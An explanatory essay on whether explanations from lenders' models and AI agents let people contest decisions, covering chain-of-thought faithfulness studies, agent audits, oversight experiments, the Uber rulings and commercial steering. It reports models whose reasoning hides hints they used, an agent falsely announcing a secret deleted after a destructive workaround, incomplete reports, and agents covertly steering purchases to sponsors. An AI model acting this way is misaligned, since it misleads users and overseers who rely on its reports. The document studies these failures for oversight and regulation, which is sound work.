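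A counterfactual may also hide a mistake in the data. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. Suppose the applicant earns €45,000 but a clerk typed €30,000. If the lender tells her that an income of €45,000 would have been enough, she will spot the error at once, but if it tells her that she needed four years in her job, she will probably just wait. The article suggests letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, so that they see more than the one the company chose.

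### Faithful explanations of wrong decisions

Even a perfectly accurate explanation may not tell the applicant whether the lender should have refused her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines this problem mathematically for counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, which looks for a few facts about a person that practically settle the decision.

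They distinguish two ways in which a decision can be wrong. The lender may refuse someone who would have repaid, but nobody can know this in advance. It may also refuse someone whose characteristics, properly assessed, put her within the risk that the lender has chosen to accept. In that case, the lender has failed by its own standard, and she has good grounds to ask it to reverse the decision.

People normally look for such errors by comparing an explanation with a rule of thumb. If LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve their chances, most applicants will suspect that something is wrong with the model. Freiesleben and colleagues worked out what such a conflict implies.

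| Method | What it reports | Rule of thumb it may contradict | What the conflict proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A very similar person who would get the opposite decision | Similar people should get the same decision | Some decision nearby is wrong |
| LIME | Which way each feature moves the score for similar people | A higher income should not count against anyone | Some score nearby is wrong |
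| Anchors | Facts that almost settle the decision for similar people | A secure, well-paid job is reason enough for a loan | Some decision nearby is wrong |

"Nearby" means among people whose data is close to the applicant's, which may or may not include her. This falls short because the error may be in someone else's decision. Suppose two nearly identical applicants each have a 45 per cent chance of repaying, and the lender wants at least 50 per cent. The model estimates 48 per cent for the first and 51 per cent for the second, so the lender refuses the first and accepts the second. The first applicant sees a counterfactual and complains, correctly, that the lender should have treated them alike. But the lender was right to refuse her, and its error was accepting the second applicant.

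The proofs rest on assumptions that favour the applicant. Her rule of thumb has to be correct in her case, and often it won't be. An exceptionally high income, for instance, can go with unstable self-employment. For LIME, the linear formula must also fit the model well enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variation the disputed feature accounts for. Otherwise, the surprising direction could be a side effect of a bad fit. For Anchors, her own reason and the one the method gives must apply to enough of the same people. Even if all these assumptions hold, she learns only that the model makes mistakes somewhere, as most models do.

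Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people other evidence. People should be able to see the data the company holds about them, run the model with corrected values, and submit facts that the model did not use. They should also learn how much their result depended on arbitrary choices during training. A lender can usually train many models that perform equally well overall but give different results for the same person. If 40 out of 100 such models would have accepted an applicant and 60 would have refused her, and if her data is correct and the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it chose, then the chance that a model drawn from this group is wrong about her is at least 40 per cent. Unlike a counterfactual, this figure is about her own case.

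Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to this evidence, and that the usual explanation methods are not enough by themselves to satisfy the right to contest a decision. This reading of the law is plausible but untested. A defender of explanations could also point to limits in their result. It covers only three methods and three rules of thumb, though they expect it to hold more widely. It assumes that the lender will correct any error it sees. It also sets aside ethical objections, such as that of the Finnish man who learned that he would have got his loan if he had been a woman. He did not need to show that the lender had misjudged his risk.

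### What language models leave out of their reasoning

None of these methods transfers easily to an AI agent, which has no short list of numbers for an examiner to vary. The obvious alternative is to read the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers or acts. This text often looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts and checked whether the models' reasoning mentioned them. In some tests, the correct answer to every sample question was in the same position. In others, the prompt suggested an answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that such suggestions shifted the models' answers substantially, but the reasoning did not mention the suggestions and argued for the suggested answers on other grounds. The article also describes later cases in which models wrote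 that they could see no hints in a question and then used one.

Companies have since trained "reasoning models" to produce much longer chains of thought, which might have been more faithful. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggestion, a visual pattern and information that it would be unethical to use. When adding the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), it did so 25 per cent of the time for Claude and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful chains of thought were also longer than the faithful ones.

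In the same study, Chen and colleagues trained a model in a way that rewarded it for exploiting hints. The model learned to use the hints, but its chain of thought mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. Training that rewards results therefore does not necessarily teach a model to report accurately how it obtained them.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models from nine families, including DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the same six kinds of hint, making 41,832 runs in all. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The reasoning acknowledged the hint at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged the user's suggestions in 53.9 per cent of cases, but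 hints that appealed to consistency in only 35.5 per cent.

These figures show that low faithfulness isn't inevitable, but they are less precise than they look, because they depend on how someone decides whether a passage of reasoning acknowledges a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On user suggestions, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance would predict. A regulator that required, say, 80 per cent faithfulness would also have to specify who measures it and how.

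Young's most important finding for users is that a keyword search found the acknowledgment in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in their output, but the search cannot establish this, because an answer is much shorter than the reasoning and leaves most of it out. Either way, users are badly informed if the product shows them only the answer. Models in the flight experiments also often left the sponsorship out of their answers.

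Exam questions with planted hints are an artificial test, and the test may be becoming less useful. If a model ignores the hints, the researcher has no cases to examine. Anthropic has said in recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, that the test no longer works on those models for this reason, although some outside researchers report that it mostly still does. Newer models will not necessarily be easier to understand. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor.

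### Agents' accounts of their own acts and costs

People who delegate a task often care more about what an agent did than about why it did it. Actions should be easier to report than reasons, because they leave traces outside the model. But in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found several agents whose reports contradicted the state of the systems they had been working on.

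Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a handful of agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, with their own email accounts, file storage and almost unlimited power to run commands. In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent emailed it a fictional password and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so with her approval it wiped its own mail setup and announced that the secret was gone. Its owner then found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, because the agent had removed only its own access. The next day, the agent published a long post about the episode, saying that such "nuclear options" work.

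Another agent gave an incomplete account of what it had found. A researcher asked it to list every email that had arrived in a 12-hour period, and it listed six. When he told it to check again, it listed 18 and gave a reason for the difference. He had no right to see any of these emails, but an owner asking the same question would have been misled by the first answer too.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for individual failures and did not try to estimate how often agents falsely report success. They studied early software that frequently broke down, and both of these agents ran on the same model, Kimi K2.5. The cases show that a confident report of success can be false, but not that most are. They also show that the best way to deal with the problem is to check the result. The owner discovered the truth about the deleted email by looking at the mailbox, without needing a theory of the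 model. When an agent reports an act, the software around it can make the same kind of check and send the user the evidence along with the report.

Costs are harder to check in advance. Cheong and colleagues count an agent's inability to give an estimate before starting work, as a builder does, among its failures of disclosure. The usual unit of cost is the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on eight models attempt 500 real programming problems, four times each, and asked them to predict how many tokens they would use. The predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (at most 0.39, where 1 would be perfect), and all the models underestimated their use.

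A wrong forecast differs from a false account of the past because an agent's token use depends partly on chance. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the most expensive of the four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Human experts' time estimates were also poor guides to token use. Nearly 7 per cent of the problems they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour. Bai and colleagues think the agents' predictions could still give early warning of an expensive task. But systematic underestimates favour whoever sells the tokens, so a user with a fixed budget would be safer with a spending cap.

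### How much the reasoning text still reveals

Despite these results, a chain of thought can still help people monitor a model. Young relays an argument by Baker and colleagues that the stated reasoning needs to vary with the behaviour the monitors worry about, but need not reflect everything that happens inside the model. If an agent mentions a commission in most cases where it favours a partner, someone who reads thousands of transcripts will discover the practice, even though many of them leave it out.

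This helps an investigator far more than it helps a single user. Suppose an agent's reasoning mentions the commission in 40 per cent of the bookings it steers. A parent who reads the reasoning behind one steered booking has a 60 per cent chance of finding no mention of it. An auditor who reads the reasoning behind ten has about a 0.6 per cent chance of finding no mention, if the omissions are independent. The calculation also assumes that the provider has not trained the model to leave commissions out of its reasoning, which outsiders would struggle to verify.

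*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the test itself, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The argument has some merit, because every explanation is selective. A model that worked through a physics problem correctly, and was also influenced by a hint, may have given a true account of most of what it did. That partial account is enough for checking the physics, but not for a principal who wants to know whether somebody paid to influence the agent, because it leaves out the influence.

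Other experiments test more directly whether the reasoning affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the model's answer changed. If it didn't, the model evidently did not need the text. The effect varied a good deal from task to task, which suggests that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model. Evidence that a model's reasoning is faithful on mathematics would therefore give a buyer little evidence that it is faithful on shopping tasks.

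Developers can also design the task so that the explanation has to be true. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate questions into a program, which separate software then ran to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of the calculation because running it produced the answer. The formula for ranking flights by price and travel time has the same advantage. In both cases, the guarantee covers only the part that runs as a program. The model may still have mistranslated the question or left a cheap flight off the list.

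Researchers can also ignore what the model writes and examine the numbers it computes while it works. They can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise from these numbers whether the model is representing a particular piece of information. Young cites such work as a way to detect facts that a model holds internally but omits from its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues reported further progress in July 2026 on reading some internal states directly. A related technique measures how strongly a model reacts to a human-defined concept. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of finding that a model is using a stand-in for caste, even when its data has no caste label.

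In principle, such methods could find a preference for sponsors that appears nowhere in the agent's text. They are the most promising answer to the claim that nobody can see inside these systems, but only a partial answer. A probe can show that information is present in the model, but not that the model used it. To test that, researchers have to alter the internal numbers and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers can recognise only the concepts they have thought to look for, and they need the model's weights, which the user of a commercial agent does not have. For now, interpretability gives the provider a better view of its own model, and it could do the same for a regulator with the power to demand access.

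### A test for a legal duty

A law that requires faithful explanations needs a way to check whether a company has supplied them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes giving each explanation a card that states, in ordinary language, what the recipient may and may not conclude from it. Researchers would first have to derive a mathematical guarantee for each statement on the card. The article does this for counterfactuals in loan decisions and for SHAP in medical diagnosis. A card for the applicant with a score of 0.35 might state that the figures compare her with group A, and that they do not show she would get the loan if she moved house.

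Nobody can derive a comparable guarantee for what a language model writes about itself, so the assurance would have to come from experiments. An examiner could replay an agent's requests with and without a particular factor, and compare the effect on its choices with what its explanations mention. The important error rates are how often an explanation omits a factor that changed the choice and how often it cites one that made no difference. For example, an explanation might cite a preference for early arrival when changing the arrival times does not change the bookings.

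In the earlier replay example, the hint about sponsors accounted for about 50 of the agent's 70 sponsored bookings. Suppose that 10 of the 70 explanations mention the sponsorship. Even if the hint caused all 10 of those bookings, the agent disclosed its influence in only 10 of about 50 cases, or about 20 per cent. That rate would fail any reasonable standard, and the examiner could calculate it without seeing inside the model.

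Showing that an agent passes takes more work than showing that it fails. To be 95 per cent confident that explanations omit a decisive factor less than 5 per cent of the time, an examiner would need 59 relevant cases in a row without an omission. For a limit of 1 per cent, the number rises to 299. Only cases in which the factor changed the agent's choice count, so the examiner would need more runs in total. This testing is affordable for a company that sells an agent to millions of people, but not for one of its customers.

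The examiner should choose the factors for the test and keep them secret, because a provider that knew them could train its model to mention only those. The examiner should also assess the text that users actually see, because Young found acknowledgments much more often in the reasoning than in the answer. A pass should lapse when the provider changes the model or the system prompt. Commissions might not need the test, since the provider's software could print them on the receipt.

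The test would still not show whether the explanation of a single decision is faithful, which matters to anyone with a legal right to that explanation. A lender with a fixed formula can run it again on CK's data, get the same score and show how each figure entered the result. A language model may produce a different decision on the next run, so the examiner can certify only how often its explanations are faithful. If 95 in 100 are faithful, a court would have to decide whether that is good enough for a person whose explanation may be one of the other five.

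## Whether people can use explanations to correct, contest or detect disloyalty

Even the 95 people whose explanations are faithful gain little unless they can use them. A refused borrower has to find a mistake or another ground for a challenge, and the user of an agent has to stop a bad purchase or notice that the agent is serving someone else. Most experiments have tested the simpler task of deciding whether to follow an AI system's advice.

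### Explanations and wrong advice

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether beer and book reviews were favourable, and answer questions from the American law school admission test. The participants received advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further, because explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

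Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and explanations made no significant difference. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so few used language models.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from a system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants accepted from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but participants overrode wrong advice only about 38 to 40 per cent of the time, with or without explanations.

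Their accuracy still improved because they accepted 4.7 percentage points more of the system's correct advice, not because they caught more errors. The system was right in 75 per cent of cases, so this added about 3.5 points to overall accuracy. If an agent steers one purchase in five and gets the other four right, explanations could make its user more likely to accept those four but still leave the steered one uncorrected.

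Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more, although the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the conclusions agreed. Seeing the conclusions conflict did not change what people did.

An explanation seems to help people avoid relying on wrong answers when it gives them something they can test, and to do little when it only gives them a reason to agree. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment in which a language model's explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on the wrong answers, however, when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations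 reduced reliance on wrong answers to difficult maze puzzles when the explanations made the answers quicker to check.

Reasoning text often fails that condition. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of thought into which the researchers had inserted errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, and they were poor at noticing omissions. A user who has no objection to a $185 record player may likewise fail to notice that the agent's reasoning leaves out its commission.

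### People overseeing agents at work

Unlike someone judging a finished answer, an agent's user can sometimes intervene before the damage is done. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking travel. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, supervise each action, do both or do neither.

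Three of the tasks had flawed plans, which most participants trusted. A measure of whether participants' trust matched the plan's quality averaged between 0.03 and 0.27 out of 1 on those tasks, compared with 0.75 to 0.97 on tasks with sound plans. Participants who could edit the plans tended to make sound ones slightly worse.

Involvement did help on two tasks. In one, the plan combined two actions into a single step, so the agent left out a transaction. None of the users who were unable to edit the plan got the right result, compared with 10 to 13 per cent of those who could. In the other, the plan was sound but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Supervising the actions raised the success rate from 3–6 per cent to 22–23 per cent, but more than three-quarters of the supervisors still ended up with the wrong trip, although they could have compared it with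 the written task. Having agents explain their plans before acting, as Desai and Riedl propose, would probably help some users in the same way but leave most errors undetected.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied tasks closer to an ordinary user's day. 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions involving email, a calendar and an airport trip. Seven of the actions went beyond anything the user had asked for. The approval requests described each action accurately and in plain words, including any amount, recipient or data involved. One group decided on all 18 actions. In another, a model approved eight harmless actions and participants decided on the other ten.

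| Unrequested action | Approved by people deciding on every action | Approved by people deciding on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% |
| All seven actions | 40% | 46% |

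A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" 81 per cent of the time. They then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. That figure is weaker evidence than the others, because Yan did not assign everyone in the group at random and its members saw only the requests their own rules produced. All three groups reported feeling in control.

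Approving an unrequested action was not always a mistake, since someone may be glad that the agent rang the airport without being asked. People who decided on every action stopped about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones, all of which would otherwise have gone ahead. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision. Accurate information before an action therefore gives people some real power to stop it. But all of these unrequested actions were visibly extra. A steered purchase would not stand out, because the user did ask for a purchase.

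Watching an agent more closely may not help people detect disloyalty. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read agents' activity records missed small but important errors. A redesigned display helped 12 participants find errors faster, but those who missed an error became more confident that the agent had done well. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), many participants watching an agent work in a browser overlooked quick steps such as adding an item to the shopping cart. Both studies were small, and neither tested hidden sponsorship.

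### The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

People contesting a decision about their livelihood have far more reason to persist than someone supervising an agent for a $10 fee. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to learn how software managed them. In July, Fortune (2020) reported their union's claims that Uber kept secret profiles of drivers, with labels such as "negative attitude", and had obstructed data requests by hundreds of drivers for years. *GDPR: drivers file a complaint against Uber* describes another case, in which four former drivers from Britain and Portugal alleged that an algorithm had dismissed them.

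According to a report by the compliance firm ComplyCloud, the district court ruled in 2021 that the drivers did not have to give a reason for wanting their data, but it accepted Uber's argument that it took no decisions covered by Article 22. ComplyCloud adds that the court denied drivers the right to see the labels because they were assessments that a driver could not verify. On that reasoning, being unable to check an assessment weakens a driver's claim to see it. However, the court ordered Ola to explain the main criteria for deducting money from drivers' earnings, after finding that it made these deductions automatically.

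In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed much of this in the drivers' favour. It found that human involvement in several of Uber's dismissals was little more than symbolic, and ordered both companies to explain more of their automated decisions. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. The drivers needed nearly three years and the help of a union and several lawyers to win a right to an explanation.

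### What led to the Uber fine

The fine that the Dutch regulator, the AP, imposed on Uber in August 2026 came about differently, through complaints from French drivers. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, explains that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took the complaints to the French regulator, CNIL, which worked with the AP because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020 and says the organisation extended it in 2021.

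Requests by individuals did play a part. PersonalData.IO (2026), in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority*, says the case grew out of its work helping users retrieve their data from platforms, although it dates the complaint to 2019. The group has an interest in claiming credit, but a news report carried by Euronext also says the drivers' requests eventually led to the investigation. Drivers also complained about how Uber handled such requests. CNIL's *UBER* (2024) connects an earlier €10 million fine for failing to inform drivers with the same drivers' complaint that they had struggled to exercise their rights.

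The fine therefore came from the regulator's investigation, which the drivers' requests helped to start. The AP found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions, so an adequate explanation cannot have exposed the practice. The important factor was that many people with the same grievance found one another and an organisation to represent them, whereas users of a shopping agent who have each overpaid by $35 have no grievance to bring them together.

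Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. According to Euronext, Uber says it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Rijo (2026) notes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the regulator, the AP, has not published its own figure. Uber has appealed the fine, which does not compensate the drivers, and PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action.

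### Ordinary requests and corrections

Most people who ask a company for their data do so without a union's help. Between 2015 and 2019, Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann sent three rounds of access requests to the makers of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany. The companies fulfilled between 15 and 53 per cent of the requests, depending on the round. The rate rose around the time the GDPR began to apply, then fell again. About a fifth to a quarter of the companies did not answer or could not be reached, and some answers were misleading. These requests were for stored data, which a company can supply much more easily than the reasons for a decision.

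American credit reports show that access can also work. In a study published in 2012, the Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 consumers check their reports. About one in four disputed an error that might affect their credit score, and about one in five obtained a correction. For about one in twenty, the correction moved them into a better risk category, which could perhaps get them a cheaper loan. The study did not measure how many people correct their reports unaided after receiving a notice of refusal from a lender, and this has apparently been studied much less. The participants had guidance and could compare the debts and payments in their reports with their own records. They would have found it harder to dispute the weight that a scoring formula gave to each debt.

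### Three true explanations of one purchase

The buyer of the record player has a receipt for $185 and no comparable record of what the agent passed over. Suppose that the shop selling the same model for $150 would have delivered it on Monday, and that the buyer never set a deadline. The provider could send any of these explanations:

- **Budget:** "The record player cost $185, which is within your limit of $200, and the shop had it in stock."
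- **Delivery:** "Of the four shops that could deliver by Friday, this one was the cheapest."
- **Partner deal:** "The shop pays our company 5 per cent of the price, or $9.25. We instruct the agent to buy from partner shops when their prices are within your limit. Another shop had the same model for $150, with delivery on Monday."

All three explanations are true. A rule that requires truthful and intelligible reasons allows the provider to send the budget explanation. A rule that requires disclosure of whatever decided the choice would cover the instruction if it was decisive, but an examiner might need hundreds of repeated runs to prove that it was. To make the provider reveal the partner deal, a rule has to specify the facts that must be disclosed.

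The rule should require the provider to disclose the commission it earned on this particular purchase, because a notice that the company "may earn a commission" would appear on honest and steered purchases alike. The rule also has to cover other benefits, because the provider could replace the 5 per cent commission with a yearly fee, or buy the shop.

Hidden instructions are harder to expose, because a provider could summarise its instruction as a preference for trusted retailers. It would be better if the rule required a list of the shops that the agent excluded or ranked lower for commercial reasons, though the list would still miss a preference that the model had picked up in training.

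The cheaper offer that the agent rejected is the most useful fact for the buyer, because a $35 difference matters whatever caused it. But an agent that searches only partner shops has no cheaper offer to reject, so the rule must also make the provider disclose where the agent searched, or set a minimum search. Disclosing a rejected offer works well for identical record players but poorly for hotels or insurance, where the provider could choose a comparison that makes the agent's choice look good.

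The delivery explanation could also hide steering. If the agent had asked whether the buyer wanted the record player by Friday, and the buyer had said yes, the provider could truthfully present the choice as the buyer's own preference. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of steering, in which a shopping assistant asks about the feature on which the favoured product does best. In its simulations, which involved no human shoppers, a mild commercial instruction had no effect, but an explicit instruction to steer only through questions did. A rule could address this by requiring the provider to also show the cheapest offer available without the Friday deadline.

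### Whether the buyer could check

The buyer can check an admission much more easily than a denial.

| Fact | If the provider discloses it | If the provider denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Another shop charged $150 | The buyer opens that shop's page | The buyer has to search other shops |
| The shop paid a commission | The provider has little reason to invent this | An investigator needs contracts or payment records |
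| An instruction favoured partner shops | The provider has little reason to invent this | An investigator needs the system prompt or many test purchases |

Following a link to a named shop might take $1 worth of the buyer's time. But if the provider falsely writes that the agent found no cheaper offer, the buyer can check only by doing the $10 search, which isn't worthwhile when steering is only occasional. Mandatory disclosure would therefore protect buyers when the provider obeys the rule, but buyers could not be expected to catch violations.

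A false statement about a price at least leaves better evidence than a vague account of reasons. An investigator who finds the $150 offer in the agent's search results doesn't need to know anything about the model to show that the provider lied. If a regulator tested a few hundred such statements a year, buyers could rely on them without checking.

Buyers would also have to act on what they learn, and the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues suggest that they may not. Even with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, participants identified the promoted books with only 35 per cent accuracy. Afterwards the researchers told everyone which books they had promoted and let them reconsider whether to keep their book or take $1. The share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that the agent had tried to persuade. But many participants may have liked their books, whereas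 a buyer who learns that the identical record player costs $35 less has a much better reason to switch.

The wording of the alternative matters too. Salvi and colleagues found that participants were most likely to choose a promoted book when the agent hedged its descriptions of the other books or made those books sound dull. The provider's software should therefore print the rival shop's name and price in a fixed format, so that the model can't word the alternative in a way that discourages the buyer.

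### An experiment with real purchases

None of these studies tests whether an explanation helps people catch an agent that is overcharging them. An experiment could give each participant a budget for several household items and let them keep whatever the agent did not spend, so that an overcharge cost them real money. The agent would steer a random fifth of the purchases to a dearer partner shop. Before each payment, participants would see one of four messages, depending on their group:

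1. the item, shop and price;
2. the same details with a truthful explanation that the provider had chosen;
3. the same details with the commission and any instruction to favour the shop;
4. everything in the third message, with the name and price of the cheapest alternative.

The main measure would be

detection = share of steered purchases stopped − share of honest purchases stopped.

Someone who approves everything scores zero, and so does someone who rejects everything, so the score separates noticing disloyalty from general suspicion. About 200 people in each group would give the researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in the share of steered purchases stopped, even if each person met only one steered purchase. The trial should run for several weeks, because people may stop reading the messages. It should end by offering participants a different agent,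 to see whether those who had been overcharged would leave. A fifth group could receive occasional false statements that no cheaper offer existed, to show how many people check.

If the provider's own explanation helped people detect disloyalty, that would be good evidence for giving principals a general right to an explanation. If only seeing the cheapest alternative helped, legislators would do better to require disclosure of that one fact. And if people kept approving overpriced purchases even when shown the lower price, someone other than the user would have to protect them.
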